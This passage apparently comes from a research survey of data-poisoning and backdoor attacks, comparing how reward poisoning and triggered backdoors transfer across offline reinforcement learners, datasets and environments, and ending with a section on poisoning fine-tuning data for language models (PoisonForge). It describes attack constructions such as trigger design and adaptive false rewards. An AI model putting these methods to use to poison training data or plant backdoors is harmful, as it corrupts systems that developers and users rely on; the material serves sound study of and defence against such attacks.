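| Walker2d medium-replay, IQL | 80.2 | −0.2 | 31.9 | 37.5 | 60.2 | 78.7 |
| Hopper medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 0.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 | 86.1 | 25.1 |
| Sum | 488.4 | 99.3 | 331.4 | 359.4 | 402.6 | 414.3 |

The policy contrast attack produced the lowest total score of the four limited attacks and the lowest score on four of the six datasets. One of those four results is doubtful, because the Hopper medium-expert score was only 6.1 points lower than under random policy promote, which is less than the reported spread between runs of either attack (6.4 and 8.4).

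Random policy promote most clearly outperformed the policy contrast attack on HalfCheetah medium-replay, where it lowered the score to 1.7 and the policy contrast attack lowered it only to 37.8. Xu and colleagues don't explain this. Medium-replay data include the clumsy behaviour of a policy early in training, so a random policy's actions may be better represented there than usual. But Walker2d medium-replay also includes such behaviour, and random policy promote left the same type of victim with a score of 60.2 there. The HalfCheetah scores varied by only about 1 point between runs, so a single lucky run can't explain the result, although the runs may all have used the same random policy.

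An attacker who could pick the best baseline for each row would reach a total of 305.3, lower than the policy contrast attack's 331.4. A real attacker could do this only if the best baseline depended on the dataset alone, because it has the dataset and could learn which attack suits it, but doesn't know which algorithm the victim uses.

### Damage as a share of what full inversion does

A loss of 10 points means more on a dataset where false rewards can take away only 14 than on one where they can take away 80. One way to allow for this is to divide the damage from an attack by the damage from full inversion:

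$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{clean score} - \text{score under attack}}{\text{clean score} - \text{score under full inversion}}.$$

For the policy contrast attack on HalfCheetah medium-expert, this gives $(91.0 - 76.2)/(91.0 - 13.1)$, or 19%. The table shows the result of the same calculation for every attack.

| Dataset and victim | Policy contrast | Random policy invert | Random policy promote | 30% of rewards inverted |
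|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, TD3+BC | 19% | 12% | 3% | 2% |
| Hopper medium-expert, TD3+BC | 27% | 10% | 20% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay, IQL | 15% | 1% | 98% | 2% |
| Walker2d medium, CQL | 62% | 12% | 31% | 31% |
| Walker2d medium-replay, IQL | 60% | 53% | 25% | 2% |
| Hopper medium-replay, CQL | 65% | 78% | −1% | 71% |
| Average | 41% | 28% | 29% | 19% |

The policy contrast attack also does the most damage on average by this measure. It is the most dependable too, because its weakest result is 15%, while each baseline has at least one result of 2% or less. An attacker who can't test the poison on the victim might care more about the weakest result than the average.

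The ranking of the other attacks depends on whether they are compared by total score or average share. Random policy invert has a much lower total score than random policy promote, but their average shares are almost equal, because promote's near-complete success on HalfCheetah medium-replay removed only 43 points. A large share can also reflect a small loss. The 62% on Walker2d medium is 8.7 points, because CQL still scored 67.7 when every reward was inverted, while the 19% on HalfCheetah medium-expert is 14.8 points.

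### Why six pairs can't separate the victim from the dataset

TD3+BC lost 19% and 27% in these tests, whereas CQL lost more than 60% twice. These results don't establish that TD3+BC is more robust, because it trained only on medium-expert data, and no other learner in the main table did. The expert recordings may have protected it, and any learner might have done as well on them.

The damage to learner $j$ on dataset $i$ can be written as

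$$D_{ij} = m + a_i + b_j + c_{ij},$$

where $m$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the effect of the dataset, $b_j$ is the effect of the algorithm, and $c_{ij}$ covers combinations that are unusually fragile or robust. With one algorithm per dataset, many different values of $a_i$ and $b_j$ fit the results equally well. The table does allow one narrower comparison. IQL lost 15% on HalfCheetah medium-replay and 60% on Walker2d medium-replay, so an algorithm's name alone doesn't predict how much damage it will suffer.

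Xu and colleagues tested several victims on only one dataset, Hopper medium-expert. They poisoned it and trained TD3+BC, CQL, AWAC and ReBRAC on it. The attack harmed all four, but AWAC did much better than the others. From the paper's description, all four learners seem to have received the same poisoned data, as a universal attack requires. Xu and colleagues don't name the surrogate there. It could have been IQL, the only learner from the main table that wasn't a victim in this test.

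The main table can't show that one surrogate's poison works on every victim, because the attacker used IQL as the surrogate against TD3+BC but had to use a different one against IQL. If IQL produces more effective poison than the other surrogates, part of TD3+BC's performance loss is due to the choice of surrogate.

Testing every victim on every dataset would settle more of this. For each dataset, the attacker would make one poisoned file using a surrogate that isn't among the victims, and every victim would train on that file. With six datasets, the five victims that appear in Xu and colleagues' tests, five seeds and all six columns of the main table, this would take 900 training runs, compared with 180 for the main table. Repeating the tests with a different surrogate would show how much the choice of surrogate matters.

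Xu and colleagues tested changes to each of the budget's limits on two datasets. The attack did more damage when they raised $C$ to match inverting 40% of the rewards, and it still worked when they lowered $C$ to match inverting 20%. Lowering $B$, the limit on a single change, from twice the largest reward to 1.5 times or exactly that reward made the attack slightly more harmful. They suggest that smaller changes spread over more records affect more policies. An attacker with the higher limit could also have made these smaller changes, so the original attack did not make the best use of its budget.

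### One backdoored dataset and nine learners

*BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) came closer to a full grid. It planted backdoors in four D4RL datasets: Hopper medium-expert, HalfCheetah medium, Walker2d medium and a lane-keeping task in the CARLA driving simulator. It then trained nine learners on each dataset. These were the first seven in the earlier table, plus PLAS-P, which chooses actions through a learned model of the recorded ones, and a plain offline version of soft actor-critic.

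The attack works in three steps:

1. The attacker trains an agent to minimise its return, which gives a harmful action for each state.
2. The attacker picks 10% of the records at random, adds a trigger to the state and replaces the recorded action with the harmful one.
3. The attacker gives each of these records a high reward, higher than 75% of the rewards in the clean data.

For the robots, the trigger sets three velocity readings to their median values. For the car, it's a white square that covers less than 1% of the camera image.

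This poison pairs the harmful action with a high reward when the trigger is present, so algorithms that use rewards learn to choose it. Behavioural cloning is immune to reward poisoning but is still vulnerable here because it copies the harmful action.

Gong and colleagues used the same poisoned data for all nine learners in each task, so their experiment tests whether one poisoned dataset works against different algorithms. They don't name the algorithm they used to train the harmful agent, so it may have been one of the nine. Without the trigger, the poisoned policies performed only 3.4% worse on average than clean ones. The table shows how much performance dropped when the trigger appeared once for 20 time steps.

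| Victim | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | CARLA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWAC | 65.7% | 67.7% | 71.1% | 48.9% | 63.4% |
| Behavioural cloning | 86.4% | 41.3% | 76.2% | 35.5% | 59.9% |
| BCQ | 57.8% | 52.1% | 61.8% | 54.4% | 56.5% |
| BEAR | 62.2% | 78.9% | 50.2% | 52.7% | 61.0% |
| CQL | 48.2% | 58.9% | 54.9% | 36.1% | 49.5% |
| IQL | 80.2% | 59.4% | 63.5% | 9.1% | 53.0% |
| PLAS-P | 82.8% | 40.0% | 74.1% | 64.2% | 65.3% |
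| Offline soft actor-critic | 0.4% | 33.8% | 47.7% | 94.0% | 44.0% |
| TD3+BC | 85.5% | 53.4% | 76.5% | 32.3% | 61.9% |
| Average | 63.2% | 53.9% | 64.7% | 47.4% | |

Gong and colleagues calculate these percentages with their own worst agent on each task as the baseline, rather than D4RL's reference returns. CQL's return on HalfCheetah fell from 4,700 to 1,710, which is 58.9% of the way down to the worst agent's −374. On D4RL's scale, the same fall is 24 points, from 40.1 to 16.0.

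To check that the backdoor caused the damage, Gong and colleagues also showed the trigger to clean agents. When the trigger appeared every 20 steps, returns fell by 3.3% for clean agents and 27.4% for poisoned ones. The timing of the trigger matters as much as the choice of victim. On Walker2d, 20 triggered steps lowered returns by 64.7% on average when they came in a row, but by 14.9% when they were spread evenly through the episode.

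Gong and colleagues conclude that none of the learners is immune. The averages support this, but some individual results don't. Offline soft actor-critic had a return of 496 on Hopper without the trigger and 497 with it. It had barely learned the task (the best clean agent earned 3,559), so the backdoor had little performance to damage. IQL, however, had learned the driving task well, and its return fell only from 420 to 379 with the trigger in view.

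The average return hides this exception. With the trigger present, the nine learners averaged 50 in the driving task, against 440 for the best clean agent. That gap overstates the attack's effect, because five of the nine earned less than 50 even without the trigger. The universal criterion is based on the best victim's return, which was IQL's 379, and a victim who chose IQL would hardly have noticed the attack.

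The grid also shows that a learner can resist one attack but not another. AWAC held up best against the policy contrast attack on Hopper medium-expert. On the same dataset, the backdoor reduced its performance by 65.7%, a larger drop than CQL's, and only PLAS-P had a larger average drop across the four tasks. This makes sense because the policy contrast attack poisons rewards, which changes which recorded actions look best, whereas the backdoor adds new actions to copy.

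Results can also differ between implementations. When the trigger appeared every ten steps on Walker2d, CQL's return fell to 2,297 in the original tests. Zhao and colleagues used the same attack as a baseline and reported a return of 1,336.

### One surrogate's poison on seven learners

In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) aimed to build a robust learner, but their tests also measure transfer. They corrupted 30% of the transitions in the medium-replay datasets for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. They changed the states, actions, rewards and next states in separate tests, and ran each learner with four seeds.

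They compared random and adversarial changes to each of these four elements. To make adversarial states, actions and next states, they trained a surrogate on clean data and searched for changes that lowered its value estimates. They used the same EDAC surrogate for every victim. EDAC trains many value networks and relies on their more pessimistic estimates. They needed no surrogate for the adversarial reward attack because it only flips the sign of the chosen rewards.

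The victims included behavioural cloning, CQL, IQL and EDAC itself. MSG, like EDAC, uses many value networks. SQL, like IQL, imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones. RIQL is Yang and colleagues' robust version of IQL. The table gives D4RL scores averaged over the three robots and four elements, with the average loss relative to clean data in brackets.

| Victim | Random changes | Adversarial changes |
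|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 23.7 (0.4%) | 20.5 (13.4%) |
| EDAC | 23.5 (68.5%) | 21.7 (71.2%) |
| MSG | 17.0 (61.5%) | 13.7 (69.9%) |
| CQL | 35.5 (42.3%) | 26.6 (66.8%) |
| SQL | 33.8 (45.0%) | 25.8 (57.5%) |
| IQL | 43.6 (31.2%) | 33.1 (46.0%) |
| RIQL | 60.0 (17.0%) | 56.2 (22.0%) |

Every learner did worse under adversarial changes on average, but whether the surrogate helped depends on which element the attacker changed. When the attacker changed actions, the surrogate helped in every case, with all seven victims scoring lower under adversarial changes than under random ones on all three robots. On Walker2d, IQL fell from 71.3 to 27.5 and CQL from 62.7 to 27.0. Poison made with EDAC's value estimates therefore transferred to learners that work very differently, including behavioural cloning, which has no value estimates. The comparison somewhat overstates the surrogate's benefit,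 because both attacks limit the largest change, and random changes usually fall well short of that limit.

For states, using the surrogate usually made the attack weaker. In 17 of the 21 comparisons, the victim scored higher under adversarial changes than under random ones. CQL scored 19.4 on Walker2d under random changes and 61.8 under adversarial ones. Even EDAC, whose own value estimates guided the attack, scored 1.0 on Hopper under random changes and 36.2 under adversarial ones. The attack lowers the value that an already trained network assigns to each altered record, but it doesn't predict what a new network will learn from those records, which is the inner level of the problem that victim-specific attacks try to solve. Skipping that step seems to matter a great deal for states.

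### The same flipped rewards in two laboratories

Yang and colleagues' adversarial reward attack is nearly the same as the random inversion baseline in Xu and colleagues' tests. Both nominally flip the signs of a random 30% of rewards, but Xu and colleagues may pick the same record more than once, so they flip only about 26%. Three combinations of dataset type and victim appear in both papers.

| Medium-replay dataset and victim | Score in Xu and colleagues | Score in Yang and colleagues |
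|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, IQL | 43.5 | 42.6 |
| Walker2d, IQL | 78.7 | 73.5 |
| Hopper, CQL | 25.1 | 49.6 |

The results for IQL agree well, but those for CQL differ by a factor of two, possibly because of a difference in CQL's settings. This discrepancy is a reason to be careful with small gaps between attacks from different papers.

In theory, flipping fewer than half of the rewards leaves the order of the policies unchanged, and this held up for most learners. When Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards on HalfCheetah, CQL scored −1.7, worse than a random policy, but the other five established learners scored between 35.8 and 47.7. The flips were not tailored to CQL, but a test on CQL alone would have made the attack look devastating. Flipping rewards shrinks the differences between policies, which makes it harder to tell the policies apart using noisy data, and CQL may be especially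 sensitive to this.

IQL's resistance to random reward inversion doesn't extend to stronger attacks. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Walker2d medium-replay, random inversion lowered its score from 80.2 to 78.7, while the policy contrast attack lowered it to 31.9 with the same nominal budget. Testing with random inversion alone would therefore have overstated IQL's robustness.

### How a more robust learner changes a universal claim

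Yang and colleagues attribute IQL's resistance to its final step, in which it imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to the better ones. They also prove a limit on the return that IQL loses to corruption. Apart from ordinary imitation errors, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $N$ is the number of records, $\zeta$ is the total corruption, and $M$ is larger when the data cover the relevant policies poorly. If the attacker corrupts a fixed number of records, the limit shrinks as the dataset grows. If the attacker corrupts a fixed share, as in the experiments, $\zeta$ grows along with $N$ and the limit stays the same. The limit is also very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of the square root is $20{,}000\,R_{\max}$, but the returns of two policies can differ by at most $200\,R_{\max}$,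 so the limit is informative only when $M\zeta/N$ is below 0.0001. The experiments are much better evidence of IQL's robustness than the theorem.

IQL remained vulnerable to false next states, which can make a few value targets extremely large or small. Training with squared error gives those targets a large influence on the network. RIQL instead uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. If the threshold between the two is 1, an error of 10 has no more influence than an error of 1, whereas with squared error it would have ten times as much. RIQL also rescales the states and uses a low estimate from several value networks, which gives less weight to records on which those networks disagree.

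The adversarial attack on Hopper's next states shows how much one such learner can change a universal claim. Under this attack, EDAC, MSG and CQL each scored 0.6, IQL scored 1.3, SQL 18.9 and behavioural cloning 19.5, for an average of 6.9. RIQL scored 65.7 on the same task. Including it raises the average only to 15.3 but more than triples the highest score. A claim based on the six older learners that the attack keeps every victim below 20 would therefore be false for RIQL.

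RIQL's advantage may be smaller in practice. For random corruption, Yang and colleagues list different settings, such as the Huber threshold and the number of value networks, depending on the robot and which element of the data is corrupted. A victim who doesn't know which element an attacker has changed can't choose settings this way.

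## How much does success depend on the dataset and the environment?

An attack can transfer to new data in three senses. In the weakest sense, the attacker can repeat the same method on a new dataset and compute fresh poison there. In a stronger sense, poison or a trigger made for one dataset works unchanged on another. In the third, an attacker who has seen only part of the victim's data can compute poison that works on the full dataset.

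The D4RL experiments in the previous section all tested the first claim, because the attackers made new poison for every dataset. To test the second claim, an attacker could compute a false reward function on Hopper medium-replay and apply it to Hopper expert, which has the same state and action spaces. This might well fail, because the false rewards could promote a clumsy policy that has support only in the first dataset.

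Of the attackers described earlier, those in *UBA-ORL* and in Demontis and colleagues' black-box tests come closest to the third claim, because they work from a sample or a substitute dataset. An attacker who controls only part of the data has to change each record more. For example, to lower an action's average reward by 2 while controlling only 10% of that action's records, the attacker has to lower each of those rewards by 20.

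### A method that has to adapt to each environment

Online backdoor attacks before SleeperNets gave an agent that saw the trigger a fixed reward of $c$ for taking the attacker's target action and $-c$ for any other action. Rathbun and colleagues use two small counterexamples to prove that attacks with such fixed rewards fail in some environments.

In the first, another action leads to later rewards whose discounted total exceeds the bonus for the target action. A larger bonus doesn't always solve this, because the later rewards may include bonuses too. Suppose the target action gives a reward of $c$ and ends the episode. Another action gives a reward of $-c$ but leads to an endless series of states, 5% of which contain the trigger, and the agent receives $c$ in each of those. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the later bonuses are worth $0.99 \times 0.05c / 0.01 = 4.95c$. Subtracting the initial $c$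 leaves $3.95c$, so the agent prefers this action however large $c$ is.

The second counterexample has a fast route and a slow route to a goal. The fast route is better, but the agent learns to take the slow one because it gives more chances to earn the bonus. The backdoor then damages normal behaviour, and a larger bonus makes this worse.

Their remedy is to make the false reward depend on what the agent currently expects to happen next. When the trigger is present, the agent receives

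$$r' = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s'),$$

where the first term is 1 for the target action $a^+$ and 0 for any other, and $V(s')$ is the value of the next state under the agent's current policy. Suppose the target action leads to a state worth 50 and another action leads to one worth 80. The false rewards are $1 - 49.5 = -48.5$ and $0 - 79.2 = -79.2$. Adding back the discounted future values gives totals of 1 and 0, so the target action wins whatever comes next. A second correction, to the reward just before the trigger, keeps the values of normal states unchanged.

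With these rewards, the best policy takes the target action whenever the trigger appears and otherwise performs the original task as well as possible. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows the values exactly, but in practice the attacker estimates them from the rewards in each finished episode. The table shows how often agents took the target action when they saw the trigger. TrojDRL-W and BadRL-M are versions of two earlier attacks with fixed rewards.

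| Environment | SleeperNets | TrojDRL-W | BadRL-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge (driving) | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% |
| Trade BTC (trading) | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% |
| Car Racing | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% |
| Breakout (video game) | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Qbert (video game) | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% |

Tests on Breakout alone would have shown little difference between the three attacks. SleeperNets preserved at least 96.5% of the agents' normal return on average. But the attackers used different budgets and bonus sizes in different environments, and every victim trained with the same algorithm, PPO. The results therefore suggest that the method works when the attacker recomputes the poison.

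It's less clear that the theory explains the attack's success. In a test on Highway Merge, Rathbun and colleagues switched off the term that cancels the future value at the trigger but kept the correction to the preceding reward. The attack still worked almost every time with a bonus of 20, while TrojDRL-W worked 57% of the time with a bonus of 40. The correction may therefore matter more than the cancelling term in this environment.

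The adaptive rewards can grow arbitrarily large, which makes them easier to detect, and they require the attacker to track the agent's values as they change during training. An attacker who releases a finished offline dataset can't track those values, and could at best use values from a surrogate.

### Why offline learners can succeed with wrong rewards

An offline dataset can limit how much damage false rewards do. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline learners on rewards that were all zero, random, or the negatives of the true rewards. The learners often produced good policies anyway.

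They attribute this to a combination of two effects. A pessimistic learner has a "survival instinct", meaning it avoids any course of action that would eventually take it outside the data. Many datasets also have a "positive bias", meaning the policies that stay inside the data happen to be good.

Recordings of a walking robot, for instance, usually stop when the robot falls. Suppose rewards can range from −1 to 1, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and walking earns 0.5 per step. If the attacker negates the rewards, walking forever is worth $-0.5/(1 - 0.9) = -5$. The data don't include what happens after a fall, so a sufficiently pessimistic learner assumes the worst, which is −1 per step or −10 in total. It therefore keeps walking, even though every step appears to lose reward.

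This works only if the learner treats a fall as leading to states the dataset doesn't cover. If the dataset marks the fall as the end of the episode, with no further rewards, falling immediately is worth about 0 and looks better than walking. Li and colleagues removed these final records from the Hopper and Walker2d datasets before training on wrong rewards, so a victim who leaves them in may be easier to mislead than the experiments suggest.

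The survival instinct also requires the learner to consider future steps. In a small grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid, a pessimistic learner reached the key with all three kinds of wrong reward, while behavioural cloning failed on the same imperfect recordings. Recordings ended early if the agent touched the lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. The pessimistic learner looked for a path it could continue, while behavioural cloning copied the most common action at each step.

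### Which D4RL datasets protect the learner

Li and colleagues trained five learners on 15 D4RL datasets, covering the usual three robots and five types of data. The learners were IQL, CQL, two algorithms with provable pessimism (ATAC and PSPI), and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a desired return.

Expert data gave the most protection against wrong rewards. All five learners performed at expert level on the Walker2d and HalfCheetah expert datasets, but IQL and CQL did less well than the other three on Hopper expert. Training with wrong rewards also often worked on Hopper random, Hopper medium and Walker2d medium, where longer recordings have higher returns because bad policies fall early. ATAC and PSPI generally did well on these datasets, in a few cases better than with the true rewards.

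Medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d come from many different policies, so a learner can stay within the data in many ways, some of which perform poorly. Learners with wrong rewards generally did worse on these datasets than learners with the true rewards. HalfCheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, so their length can't be used to tell good behaviour from bad. On the HalfCheetah datasets other than expert, learners with wrong rewards usually did no better than behavioural cloning.

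The results for CQL are hard to reconcile. Li and colleagues write that CQL with wrong rewards almost completely fails on all Walker2d datasets, but they also list it among the learners that reach expert level on Walker2d expert. Xu and colleagues found that CQL kept most of its score on Walker2d medium with every reward inverted. The two groups' results might differ because they used different settings or handled falls differently.

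Li and colleagues suggest measuring a dataset's positive bias by training a learner on the three wrong rewards and taking its lowest true return, $J_{\min}$. If $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return, the bias is

$$\frac{J^*}{J^* - J_{\min}}.$$

If the best return is 100, the bias is 10 when the lowest return is 90 and 1.25 when it is 20. If the wrong rewards do no harm, the bias is infinite, as it was for ATAC on Hopper expert and Walker2d expert. A data owner could use the same test to estimate how much harm a reward poisoner could do, although the estimate depends on the learner used.

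### What this means for reward poisoning

None of these wrong rewards were optimised poison, so it takes a further argument to apply the results to attacks. For an ideal pessimistic learner, the argument is short. Reward poisoning leaves the set of supported policies, $\Pi$, unchanged, so the victim's true return can't fall below

$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi).$$

If every policy supported by an expert dataset scores between 95 and 100, the attacker can lower the score by at most five points, even with an unlimited budget. If a mixed dataset supports policies that score between 10 and 100, the attacker can lower the score by up to 90 points.

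The HalfCheetah medium-expert results fit this. The dataset's recordings have scores from 0 to nearly 100, and Li and colleagues found that performance fell as the rewards diverged further from the true ones. Full inversion also removed most of the score on this dataset in Xu and colleagues' tests. None of the six datasets in their main table consists only of expert data, so the policy contrast attack's average damage might be smaller if the table included such datasets.

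Expert data aren't always safe. Li and colleagues point out that an expert who acts partly at random may occasionally take very bad actions. Behavioural cloning would rarely copy those actions, but a reward poisoner could make them look best to a learner that treats them as supported by the data. The survival instinct also doesn't protect against attacks that add harmful actions to the data, as BAFFLE does.

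Collecting more varied data can improve the best policy available when the rewards are correct, but it can also increase the number of bad policies that false rewards could lead the learner to choose.

### When a target policy is cheap to teach

The structure of an environment can also make some behaviour impossible to teach without large changes to the rewards. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) considers an online attacker who changes rewards while the victim trains for $T$ episodes. The attacker wants the victim to follow a target policy, $\pi^\dagger$, in nearly all of them. An attack is efficient if the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average change per episode shrinks towards zero.

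They assume a "linear" environment, in which each state and action has a list of $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $\phi(s,a) \cdot \theta$. The probabilities of the next states are also linear in the features. Because all actions share the weights $\theta$, a false reward for one action changes the rewards the learner estimates for other actions.

The attacker looks for false weights, $\theta^\dagger$, that make the target policy look best by the largest possible margin, $\varepsilon$. In every state that the target policy visits, the weights have to satisfy

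$$Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every other action } a,$$

$$\phi(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \cdot \theta^\dagger = \phi(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \cdot \theta.$$

The first condition makes the target action better than the alternatives. The second leaves the target action's reward unchanged, so the attacker changes rewards only when the learner chooses another action, as in Rakhsha and colleagues' attack. The third limits the length of the weight vector to $\sqrt{d}$, though the weights can differ between steps of an episode. Finding the largest margin, $\varepsilon^*$, under these conditions is a convex program, so standard software can solve it. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that an attack requiring only a small total change to the rewards exists exactly when $\varepsilon^*$ is positive.

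A one-step environment with two features illustrates the margin. The features' true weights are 1 and 0.5, and the attacker wants the victim to choose Middle.

| Action | Features | True reward | False reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.75 |
| Right | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Middle | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Middle's reward has to stay at 0.9, so the false weights must add up to 1.5. The attacker does best by setting both to 0.75, which gives a margin of 0.15. Suppose the victim's total regret, the reward it loses by not always choosing the apparently best action, is 30 over 10,000 episodes. It can then depart from Middle at most $30/0.15 = 200$ times. The attacker has to change the reward by 0.25 on each departure, for a total of at most 50. With a larger margin, the victim would depart less often.

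Now suppose Middle's features are (0.4, 0.4), so its reward is 0.6. The weights must still add up to 1.5, so Left or Right must appear to have a reward of at least 0.75, and the best margin is −0.15. If the attacker lowered the rewards for both Left and Right, the victim would still receive 0.6 from Middle, estimate that the weights add up to 1.5, and go back to Left or Right. To prevent this, the attacker would have to change Middle's own reward in nearly every episode, so the total corruption would grow in proportion to $T$.

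### Robust for which learner, and against which target?

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues present this robustness as a property of the environment, but they prove it for only one learner, LSVI-UCB, which fits a linear value estimate and favours actions that it is uncertain about. They call an environment attackable if, for every no-regret learner, some attack succeeds with little corruption. The attack can be chosen to suit the learner, as in victim-specific poisoning. One resistant learner is therefore enough to prove that an environment isn't attackable.

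Another learner might still be easy to attack in the same environment. In the second version of the example, if a learner ignored the features and kept a separate average reward for each action, the attacker could mislead it just by lowering Left's reward to 0.5 whenever the learner tried Left.

One resistant learner is enough to defeat a universal attack, however, so a negative margin rules out a cheap one on any class that includes LSVI-UCB. A positive margin gives the attacker more than the definition requires, because the same false weights work against every no-regret learner. (When the margin is exactly zero, the proof rules out only attacks of the form that the program describes.)

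The result also applies to one target policy at a time. In the robust version of the example, the attacker could target Right instead of Middle. False weights of 0 and 0.5 would give Left a reward of 0, Middle 0.2 and Right 0.5, so the margin would be at least 0.3. Right earns less than Middle, so an attacker who only wanted to cause damage could do more harm with a smaller attack by targeting Right. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the program to sets of target policies, but only if the policies visit the same states.

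The paper also describes a black-box attack that estimates what it needs to know about the environment while the victim trains. Under additional assumptions, its attack cost grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. If this attack can't find a suitable set of false rewards, another attack might still succeed.

### How well the margin predicts attacks

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the program on three simulated tasks. The attacker tried to make HalfCheetah run backwards, MountainCar climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum stay horizontal instead of upright. Because these tasks aren't linear, the researchers first trained neural networks to produce features that make each task approximately linear. They collected 100 of these learned environments that the program predicted were vulnerable and 100 that it predicted were robust, and ran each attack for up to 20,000 episodes.

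The two measures of success are whether the attacker's effort levelled off and whether the victim learned the target behaviour. Each cell gives the results in that order.

| Task | Predicted vulnerable, attack succeeded | Predicted robust, attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100%, 100% | 94%, 91% |
| MountainCar | 100%, 98% | 92%, 88% |
| Pendulum | 100%, 97% | 95%, 93% |

The predictions were more reliable for vulnerable environments, where 97–100% of attacks succeeded, than for robust ones, where 88–95% failed. But the tests cover only three underlying tasks. Feature training involves chance, so the same task can be vulnerable in one run and robust in another. The program therefore predicts how an attack will fare on a particular learned representation. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues warn that there may be no guarantee for the original environment, although they conclude that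 the program accurately predicts success there.

The argument that the attack needs few changes also depends on online learning, where the attacker changes data only when the victim departs from the target. In an offline dataset, every record the attacker changes adds to the total, whatever the victim does later. A positive margin therefore doesn't imply that an attacker could poison a D4RL dataset with few changes.

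### Which classification datasets resist poisoning

For simple classifiers, the data can also matter more than the choice of attack. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, tested four attacks on linear classifiers. The attacker knew the victim's data and algorithm and added poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data. The four attacks did about the same damage as each other on most datasets, but the damage varied more than tenfold across datasets.

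The table shows the results of the best attack on a linear support vector machine. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Dogfish contains images of dogs and fish, Adult contains census records, and Enron contains emails.

| Dataset | Clean error | Added error (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 vs 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6 vs 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
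| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 vs 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The last two columns describe the data along the direction that the clean classifier uses to tell the classes apart. Separation is the distance between the class averages, spread is the standard deviation within the classes, and the permitted range is how far apart poisoned examples can be. Datasets resisted poisoning when the separation was large compared with both the spread and the permitted range.

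Suya and colleagues explain this with an upper limit on the damage. The victim chooses the classifier with the lowest total loss, and the clean classifier is always an option. The poisoned classifier's error is therefore at most the clean classifier's loss plus the poisoning rate times the largest loss that a permitted example could cause. With a clean loss of 0.05, a poisoning rate of 3% and a largest loss of 4, the error is at most $0.05 + 0.03 \times 4 = 17\%$. Well-separated classes reduce the clean loss, and a narrow permitted range reduces the largest possible loss.

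Clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. Poisoning raised the error by only 3.2 points on Adult, which had the highest clean error, and raised it most on Filtered Enron, which had the lowest clean error because it leaves out the 3% of emails closest to the decision boundary. For Adult, the two ratios track the added error well only when they are calculated on examples that the clean classifier gets right, as they are in the table.

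Suya and colleagues claim only a correlation between these ratios and the damage, but they did test one way of changing the permitted range, by filtering suspicious examples out of Enron. The filter raised the ratio of separation to permitted range from 0.01 to 0.11. The attack still increased the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with 2.9% to 34.8% without the filter.

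## Does one poisoned dataset work on many language models?

Developers usually take a base model already trained on a very large body of text and fine-tune it on a smaller dataset. An attacker who poisons the smaller dataset may not know which base model the developer will use, how large it is or how the developer will fine-tune it. Some developers also use one of several algorithms to train the model on people's preferences between pairs of responses. Changing any of these choices creates a different victim.

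### Ten poisoned examples and twelve models

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 openly available models on 1,000 ordinary examples and ten poisoned ones. The attacker wants the model to mention a particular year, animal, place or person whenever it does a certain task, such as writing a poem from a title. The attack uses no trigger phrase. In some versions, any member of a category counts, such as any year from 1970 to 2025.

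The attack success rate is the share of responses to 500 new prompts for the target task that contain the attacker's word. Spillover is the same share for 500 prompts from 50 unrelated tasks. The success rate also counts poems in which a clean model would have used the word anyway, which could matter for a word like "birds".

The table gives results for the poem task, averaged over 16 versions of the poison. The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

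| Model | Mean success | Success of the best version | Mean spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 38.4% | 72.9% | 0.19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.6% | 81.5% | 0.46% |
| Qwen-2-3B | 30.1% | 73.7% | 0.25% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 33.7% | 84.9% | 0.21% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.9% | 57.1% | 1.33% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 37.1% | 80.7% | 0.18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8% | 86.3% | 1.38% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 46.5% | 91.5% | 0.16% |
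| Gemma-2-9B | 35.8% | 70.8% | 0.25% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 32.7% | 77.5% | 0.74% |
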